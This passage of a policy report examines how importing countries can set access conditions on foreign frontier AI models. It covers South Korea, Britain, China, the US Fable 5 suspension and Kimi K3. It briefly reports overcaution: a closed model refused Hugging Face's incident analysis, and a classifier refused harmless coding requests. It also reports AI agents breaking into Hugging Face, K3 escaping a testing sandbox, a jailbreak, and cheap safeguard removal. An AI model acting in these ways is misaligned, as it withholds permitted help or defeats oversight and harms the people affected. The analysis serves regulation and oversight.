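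The law applies to foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea. A foreign company without an office there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds, which ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* sets out:

- total annual revenue above 1 trillion won, or about $750 million;
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or about $7.5 million; or
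- at least one million daily users in South Korea.

The largest American developers easily exceed the first threshold. A small company that publishes open weights and earns little might exceed none of them, even if many South Koreans run its model on their own machines.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the Act. The ministry can investigate, but IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* links penalties to failing to notify users about AI, appoint a representative, or comply with the ministry's orders. A company that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct the violation. Article 43 caps the fine at 30 million won, or about $22,500. For a company with 1 trillion won in revenue, that is 0.003%, a thousandth of the EU's 3% maximum. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year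 after the Act took effect.

In September 2025, the ministry said that no domestic or foreign model met the compute standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. The ministry does not appear to have named a foreign model as covered since then. The leading models of late 2026 have very probably passed 10²⁶ operations, but developers rarely publish the figure, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the ministry should ask about.

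Critics disagree about whether the Act requires too much or too little. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects to blunt compute thresholds and to reporting that focuses on process instead of performance. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) asked for more precise definitions. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* describes the law as "largely an empty shell" because of its delays and exemptions. For frontier models, the criticism that the Act requires too little is more convincing. A developer with a safety framework could meet most of Article 32 with its existing documents, and it has little to lose if those documents are poor.

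The Act still gives South Korea a legal definition of the relevant models, a representative to contact, a duty to report results, and a ministry that can investigate, all of which Britain lacks. The British committee's proposals would add independent evaluators and the power to block a release.

### A schedule of access conditions

An importing country could turn the committee's ten gaps into conditions that a developer must meet to sell a model there. The schedule below does this for a hypothetical British regulator. The committee did not propose these deadlines or penalties, which are illustrative.

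| Condition | Evidence | Who checks | If the developer fails | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay within published risk limits | A safety case that compares the model with each limit | Regulator, advised by AISI | No launch, or vetted users only | Partly: tests can measure abilities but can't rule out hidden misalignment |
| 2. Give testers access | Access 30 days before launch, including a version with few safeguards | AISI | Launch moves back a day for each day lost | Yes |
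| 3. Have safety claims verified | An external evaluator's signed opinion on the unredacted risk report | Regulator | No launch without the opinion | Yes, though evaluators are scarce |
| 4. Control internal use | Records of internal deployments, containment tests and logs | External evaluators inside the company | Regulator can refuse the public model but can't stop the internal one | Needs powers abroad |
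| 5. Reassess after material changes | Notice of each new version, with repeated tests | AISI, on a sample | Return to the last approved version | Yes, for changes the developer declares |
| 6. Report incidents and near misses | A report within 72 hours of an alert, and same-day copies of reports filed elsewhere | Regulator, using reports from victims and researchers | Fine, or suspension for concealment | Copies yes; finding unreported near misses needs powers abroad |
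| 7. Be able to stop the service | An unannounced drill on British test accounts, including those with cloud companies | Regulator | No new customers until a drill succeeds | Yes |
| 8. Pass extra tests before publishing weights | Results after testers try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model | AISI | British firms may not host the model or build on it | Testing yes; preventing publication needs powers abroad |
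| 9. Accept liability | A British representative and proof of insurance | Regulator and courts | No sale | Yes, if insurers will provide cover |
| 10. Let staff speak | Contracts that allow reports to the British regulator | Regulator, using contract samples and tips | Fine | Contracts yes; preventing dismissal needs powers abroad |

The first condition depends on the British government as much as on the developer, because ministers would first have to publish limits specific enough to test. "No serious biological risk" is too vague, but testers could measure whether novices using the model complete certain laboratory tasks more often than those using only a search engine.

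Suppose a developer submits a model that gives novices dangerous help when testers switch off its safeguards, but almost none when the safeguards are on. The regulator could allow access through an API, where the developer keeps the safeguards running, and require the developer to monitor attempts to bypass them. If the developer wanted to publish the weights, the same results would justify a refusal, because users could remove the safeguards.

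The regulator would need a definition of an incident that doesn't depend on deaths or large financial losses. It could start with the committee's September letters to the companies. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), its possible questions covered deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing. This list would cover most of the warning signs that OpenAI saw before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

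Duff Gordon points out that OpenAI doesn't always control hosted models. For the shutdown drill, the regulator could therefore require each cloud company that hosts a model to sign an undertaking to suspend it on request.

#### Conduct in another country

The committee wants the new regulator to be able to pause high-risk training. British law can grant that power over training done in Britain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But a British official can't enter a data centre in Texas and stop a training run, and a developer there could ignore a British order to pause unless it feared losing British customers.

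Even that threat is poorly suited to a dangerous model that the company uses only internally, because refusing the company's older public model would hurt British customers without making the internal one safer. A condition on access works better for obtaining information. The regulator could require the company to describe how it contains its internal models, and require an evaluator's opinion on whether the description is accurate. Officials could then warn hospitals and banks about a risk, although they couldn't remove it.

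Narayan told Parliament that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify claims about how companies develop and operate AI. If chips could eventually produce trustworthy records of large training runs, for example, a foreign regulator might check a developer's account of them without visiting its facilities, though it would still have no legal power to stop a run.

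### Whether a small market should write its own rules

One objection to national conditions is that they would add work without improving safety. A developer's models pose much the same risks in London as in Seoul, and if 20 countries each demanded a report in their own format, specialists would spend their time rewriting the same results. Microsoft's Ginny Badanes told British parliamentarians in February that the problem was fragmentation, and that varied national approaches might fail to address the wider risks. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* also reports that Meta does not build separate models for different countries, so a small country's requirement is unlikely to change a model's design.

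A small market can avoid most of this cost by adopting requirements that developers already meet elsewhere. Meta's practice also supports this reply, because one set of tests can serve many countries if the model is the same everywhere. Britain could ask for the Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice prepare for the AI Office, the external evaluations behind it, and copies of incident reports filed in Brussels or California. South Korea could easily do the same, since any model above its 10²⁶ threshold is also above the EU's 10²⁵. A developer that sells in Europe would then only need to send the documents to another office and answer its questions.

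The regulator would then need its own rules only where nobody else has suitable ones. In the schedule above, it would mainly need them for the national risk limits, near-miss reports, the shutdown drill and the contract terms for staff. The drill and the contract terms would cost a large company very little.

Borrowing the EU's Code has drawbacks. A country that copied it without adding risk limits would, like the EU, let each company set its own. Meta and the leading Chinese developers haven't signed the Code, so they may have no Model Report to share. The EU could also relax its requirements. If it did, a British law that referred to the Code as amended from time to time would weaken automatically, while one that fixed the 2025 text would slowly go out of date. The regulator would probably do best to set a minimum in law and accept any foreign document that meets it.

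Reusing documents addresses the complaint about cost much better than it addresses Reynolds's objection. Low compliance costs would matter to a developer deciding whether to stay in the British market, but probably not to a US government that wanted to withhold a model from Britain.

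## National filing rules and suspensions of foreign models

Several governments have already kept an AI service out of their market until the company complied with local law. China requires advance approval for public AI services that could influence opinion. Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia suspended foreign chatbots already on the market over privacy or sexual images. None of these cases was about a dangerous capability or a loss of control, but they show that companies will quickly change a product to stay in a market and that regulators sometimes check very little.

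### Who has to file in China

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. According to AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through an API, but not to companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public.

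A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a vague phrase that in practice covers most public chatbots. Officials can inspect the service and ask where the training data came from. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can order it to suspend the service.

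Companies that run their own models file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. An app that only calls an already filed model needs a simpler registration with a local office. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) explains that registering this way normally avoids a review of the underlying model's training. Each app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

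By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Sabio gives 988 filings and 598 registrations for the end of June, so filings grew by 26% and registrations by 60% in four months. The regulator's notice doesn't include the number of refusals, so it is hard to judge how difficult approval is to get.

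Chambers' law guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that unfiled services in China risk removal and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules. China therefore enforces its conditions on a larger scale than any other country in this comparison has attempted.

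### What the Chinese tests measure

The tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it isn't binding by itself. But it is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation published by Georgetown University's CSET, lists 31 risks that a model's answers should avoid. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, defamation, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

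To assess a model, testers draw random samples from banks of questions:

| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

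The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything political. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects. The standard also bars a company from using a source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled material is illegal or "unhealthy".

These pass marks apply to the combined score across all risks, so a model could fail every question on one risk and still pass. The main question bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 badly could still score 97.5%. With the minimum of 20 such questions in the refusal test's bank of 500, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would still pass with 96%.

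A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers, since one bad answer usually does limited harm, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a nerve agent. The standard has no test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its operators' control. Its closest requirements are ordinary security measures. Companies must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor for malicious inputs, and separate the machines used for training from those that serve customers.

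*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that Chinese regulators are willing to impose capability-based safety standards. The thresholds show that regulators are willing to set numbers themselves, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves that to developers. But the thresholds measure a model's answers to questions, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

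Chinese policy does address these dangers elsewhere. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a government-backed framework, published in September 2025, that covers loss of control and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it may preview future standards. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported on a third version of the framework in September 2026.

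China's rules for AI agents come closer to requiring evidence of controllability. A policy issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard includes tests and pass marks, China could add them to a filing system that already handles hundreds of services a year, while other countries would first have to build such a system.

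### How foreign companies get in

The Interim Measures don't exclude foreign models outright. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer their models in mainland China, so the filing rules aren't the only reason Chinese users can't get them.

Apple gained approval to offer its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, in China by using a Chinese company's model. The features use Alibaba's Qwen in China and models based on Google's Gemini elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. The state newspaper Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports that Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the registration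 on 8 July 2026. Samsung was also on the list of approved services.

In the autumn, after registration, China's industry ministry also approved the Alibaba models for use on new iPhones, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. Apple then announced a test version with some of the features for early November, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). That was about two years after the American launch.

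Apple's entry into China is weak evidence that a strict condition makes a foreign developer improve its model, because Apple replaced the model with one from Alibaba. China could accept this outcome because Alibaba's models are among the best available. Most importing countries have no domestic model of that quality, so their users would be left with a worse model if foreign developers refused to meet a condition.

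### Suspensions in four countries

The other four governments acted after a service had attracted users, and all used laws that could apply to any online company.

| Service and country | Legal ground | Period of suspension | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | EU data protection law | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 28 |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | 15 February to 28 April 2025, for new app downloads | 72 |
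| Grok in Indonesia | Rules against prohibited content on online platforms | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | 22 |
| Grok in Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act | 11 to 23 January 2026 | 12 |

#### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted ten days after a fault at OpenAI showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. It objected that OpenAI didn't explain how it used personal data, had no legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself.

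In April the Garante set conditions for OpenAI's return. The company had to publish a clear notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, let them correct or delete false information, and ask users their age. OpenAI made enough of these changes to resume service by the end of the month, and anyone could confirm the new notice and the age question by visiting the site.

The harder issue was whether OpenAI had been entitled to train on the data at all. The Garante continued its investigation until December 2024, when it fined the company €15 million, a decision OpenAI contested. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for about 20 months.

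#### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app, and DeepSeek agreed. New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Apostol's *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea* notes that people who already had the app could keep it, although officials advised them not to enter personal information, and that the web version stayed open.

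The commission inspected the service in the meantime and announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had transferred users' information and prompts without permission (Lee and Yim, 2025, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*). It demanded that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred, and publish a privacy policy in Korean (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*). DeepSeek had already added age verification and fixed several security weaknesses.

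Downloads resumed four days later, although DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. South Korean officials could read the new privacy policy, but confirming that no copy of the prompts survived on servers abroad would have been much harder. In November 2025, the commission issued a finding that covered the company's corrective steps during a government competition for good administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. This is some evidence of follow-up, but a competition entry is much weaker evidence than a published audit.

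#### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual images of real people, including children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok, and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same the next day. The Malaysian regulator had sent X and xAI two notices demanding effective safeguards, and it blocked Grok because the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse.

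X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. It then stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and blocked such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access after its regulator concluded that X had added the safeguards it wanted. Indonesia restored access after X sent a letter listing its measures. The Indonesian ministry made access conditional on X's continued compliance and said it would keep testing the measures. Neither government appears to have published test results.

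These image safeguards are the closest thing to an AI safety condition in the four suspensions, because they changed what the system would do for a user. They were also easy to check, since an official can simply ask Grok for a forbidden image, a method that would not work for hidden misalignment.

All of the companies came back, the slowest after ten weeks. A regulator could use the same procedure to enforce a safety condition, for example by stopping new downloads until a developer hands over its unredacted risk report. But once downloads had resumed in South Korea, DeepSeek had less reason to make any remaining changes, so a regulator should check the most important changes before it restores access.

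### Kimi K3 and the case for testing every model

After DeepSeek's app was suspended in South Korea, people there could still download the model behind it, R1, because DeepSeek had published its weights in January 2025. The same problem became much more urgent in the United States in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. It became the first Chinese model to beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, at a much lower price. Chinese models already handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

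US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, or training K3 on the outputs of a stronger model, Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much influence on K3. Officials considered banning Chinese models from government systems, restricting commercial transactions under emergency powers, and having intelligence agencies send warning letters. The accusation concerns intellectual property, however, so settling it wouldn't establish whether K3 was safe to use.

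Just Security reports that 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft shared online a separate letter supporting open weights on the grounds that they make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Both companies have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power.

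Anthropic didn't sign the letter from the 179 companies. In a blog post that Just Security quotes, it opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also called for safety tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Just Security endorses the tests but suspects that the distillation policies would mainly remove Anthropic's cheaper competitors.

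Under Just Security's proposal, the United States would admit any model, whoever made it, that passed the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Testing would continue after release, and a model would lose access if a serious flaw emerged. China could hardly object to screening before release, since it requires such screening itself, although its tests are about content.

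Equal testing is attractive mainly because it targets the danger directly. A model's country of origin doesn't establish that it is safe. American models broke into Hugging Face and at least three other organisations in 2026, and the Chinese model K3 got around a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, as researchers told Reuters in the report carried by The Standard. Equal treatment also makes a condition on access easier to defend under trade law. The tests seem feasible, because a US government agency has already made a preliminary assessment of K3.

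Just Security goes too far in claiming that passing the tests would reduce the risk "to a manageable level". METR couldn't rule out serious misalignment in Anthropic's models even with the company's cooperation, and a few tests of a downloaded model would reveal less. The three tests would also leave out questions about the developer, such as whether it reports incidents and who can demand its users' data. A regulator could ask every company these questions, but it might find the answers of foreign companies harder to verify than those of domestic companies.

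Applying the same tests to all developers may also produce unequal results. A model that is safe only with its safeguards on might pass as a closed service but should fail if its weights can be downloaded. Chinese developers would then fail more often because they publish the weights of more of their best models. The same rule would apply to an American company that published its weights.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

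Downloaded weights keep working on any suitable hardware, so the developer cannot switch off a copy or force users to install a safer version.

Users can also change the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Researchers have done much the same to a closed OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service, using ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing. OpenAI can inspect what customers upload, close their accounts and withdraw the altered model, but nobody has these controls over a copy on a private machine. Such changes also use far too little computing for the EU's guidelines to count the person making them as a "provider".

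Altered copies are hard to block because changing a single parameter gives a file a new digital fingerprint, so a ban on the old fingerprint no longer covers it. It works better for a government to publish the fingerprints of the versions that have passed its tests and require certain users to run only those.

The size of the largest models currently limits who can run them. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, and processing questions requires more. Few individuals own such equipment, so most people who use K3 depend on a company that hosts it. Smaller models are much harder for a government to restrict, because many run on an ordinary computer.

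Restrictions also hinder defenders. While investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to analyse the evidence. The model treated the request as a hacking attempt and refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and got the analysis it needed.

### Where a government can still impose conditions

The best time to stop a dangerous open-weight model is before publication, but only the developer's own government can easily stop it then. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on core technology, including weights, for models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. K3 is above the size threshold. The draft exempts technology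 that is already public and offers streamlined licences for open-source exports, so it may not prevent many releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that since 16 October, while the draft is pending, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The United States has some influence over Chinese releases through computing power. A rule in force since November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all such access could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. That loss could delay a successor to K3, but it would not affect K3 itself, which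 is already published. Few importing countries control enough chips to attempt anything similar.

After a model's weights are published, an importing country has to regulate the businesses that make the model available to users. Cloud hosts matter most for a model as large as K3. Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon has far more to lose than Z.ai from defying a local regulator. A government could require hosts to serve only tested versions, keep approved safeguards around them and suspend them on request. The host would then do much of what a closed model's developer does. A customer could still rent servers and load an altered model onto them, so the rule would also need to cover customers who run models for the public.

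App stores are easier for governments to regulate, because two companies distribute most phone apps outside China. When DeepSeek suspended its app in South Korea, new downloads stopped on both companies' stores. A government could also require the stores to check that an app complies before listing it, as China does. But the stores have no control over websites or downloaded weights.

A government needs no new powers over foreign companies to set conditions on what it buys. It can refuse to buy any product built on an untested model and write the same condition into its contracts with hospitals, schools and defence suppliers. This protects some of the most sensitive users and may persuade sellers to get a model tested for all their customers, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the model and using it.

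Commercial users are the most numerous of these businesses and the hardest to supervise. Banks and hospitals already answer to regulators, who could ask which model they use and whether it matches the fingerprint of a tested model. But firms often adapt open models to their own work. About 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen alone, and no authority could test them all. An authority could let firms make minor changes if they repeat a short set of safety tests themselves, and save full evaluations for versions that many people use or that control something important.

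Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors, and cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that some employees get around workplace bans, but not that their use is more dangerous than the use the bans prevented. Such evasion is still a good reason to make tested versions of open models cheap and easy to find on local cloud services. Most businesses would then have little reason to use an untested copy, and inspectors could concentrate on the few that did.

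## The US order that cut off foreign users, and how much leverage importers have

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user. The order came from the exporting country and wasn't a response to any importer's safety rules. But it matters for access conditions because a country that can lose a model overnight may not have the leverage to set terms for it.

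### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

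Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials about Fable 5 on Thursday, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and used it to obtain information about cyberattacks.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials phoned at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said the officials gave no details in that call. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive,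 Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei had argued that the jailbreak was narrow.

The formal directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the 90 minutes seem to belong to the earlier phone call, although a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) links them to the directive. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

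British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Project Glasswing but then learned that it couldn't. Some members of the programme kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

The technical grounds for the order look weak, though most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed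 that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### The terms on which access returned

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations while Anthropic continued talking to the government about partners abroad. By September, at least one foreign body, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5.

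According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. It promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help them, and computing power for their research.

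In under three weeks, the US government obtained testing before release, notice of misuse and a change to the product. It did so by threatening the company's sales in every country and the work of its foreign staff. Many importing countries would like the same concessions, but an importer can threaten only the sales in its own market.

### A voluntary review with secret criteria

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order creates a review of powerful models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing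 it to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners.

Under the order's text, the period ends with the first release to selected partners, and the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

In practice, developers may find it hard to decline. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A developer that refused would know that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. According to Mondaq, it had already done this to the chipmaker Nvidia.

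The order itself provides no remedy if a developer refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the possible gaps, along with criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the risks.

The administration finished the detailed framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the framework in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays a leak to Axios that open-source models are exempt. If so, the review would miss the models that are hardest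 to withdraw after release.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that a government may test frontier models before release but objects to unlimited discretion. A developer can't know in advance whether its model will count as covered, what happens if the 30 days run out, who gets early access or how to appeal. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which release goes ahead by default, and written reasons for any restriction.

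Keeping the tests themselves secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. De Mooy answers that export rules have long handled this problem. For encryption, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls and kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model.

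Because of this secrecy, an importing country can't rely on the American review in place of its own. A regulator in Seoul can't judge whether a foreign test is good enough without knowing what the testers measured or what they found. The tests are also narrow. A model with no unusual hacking ability could still help someone make a biological weapon. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access its work depends on.

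Importers may be able to use the audits promised under a later American accord. On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page voluntary accord with the White House, which includes audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An importing country could make access conditional on seeing the auditor's findings, which would require little extra work from the developer once the audit existed.

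### The argument that importers can set terms

A developer that gives up a country's market loses the revenue from it but saves little more than the cost of running the model there, because it has already paid for training. American developers also need growth abroad to justify their valuations. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion.

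A company that faces a strict rule in one large market can leave that market, build a special version for it, or follow the rule everywhere. If a special version costs too much, the company often follows the rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on products sold far outside Europe.

For AI, the effect should be strongest for rules about training and testing, because a developer would have to train and evaluate a second model to avoid them elsewhere. It should be weaker for rules about what a model may show its users, because a developer can adjust filters by country, as X did when it blocked Grok's sexual images where they were illegal. A country may therefore do more to improve safety abroad by demanding better evidence than by demanding stricter filters.

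Competition between developers also gives importers leverage. If one company refuses a condition and two others accept it, the country still has frontier models, and the first company loses customers there to its rivals. The threat to exclude a developer is much less believable if all developers refuse together, or if only one makes a model good enough for the country's needs.

Small countries can gain leverage by acting together. One proposed international agreement would take effect only once its members accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, so a small country could commit without the risk of facing the developers alone. The EU has around 18% of world GDP but only about 5% of world population, so it couldn't bring the agreement into force by itself. Together, the EU and India would pass both thresholds, with roughly 21% of GDP and 23% of population. However,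 they want very different things from AI, and the thresholds don't measure how much members spend on frontier models.

Cutting off buyers also harms the exporter. Leicht, whose wider argument goes the other way, writes that a complete cutoff would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. After the June order, politicians across Europe called for home-grown alternatives. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that restricting access pushes allies and rivals to develop them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that countries shut out of American models may turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

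### Leicht's case for securing supply first

Leicht disagrees, and thinks a country that excludes a developer hurts itself more than the developer. Firms using even a slightly weaker model could lose business, much as financial traders lose money if their connection is a fraction of a second slower. A government with weak AI may struggle to process the filings, legal challenges and automated messages that others produce with strong AI. Criminals and hostile states will attack with near-frontier models whatever a country's own law allows, so its defenders need models at least as good.

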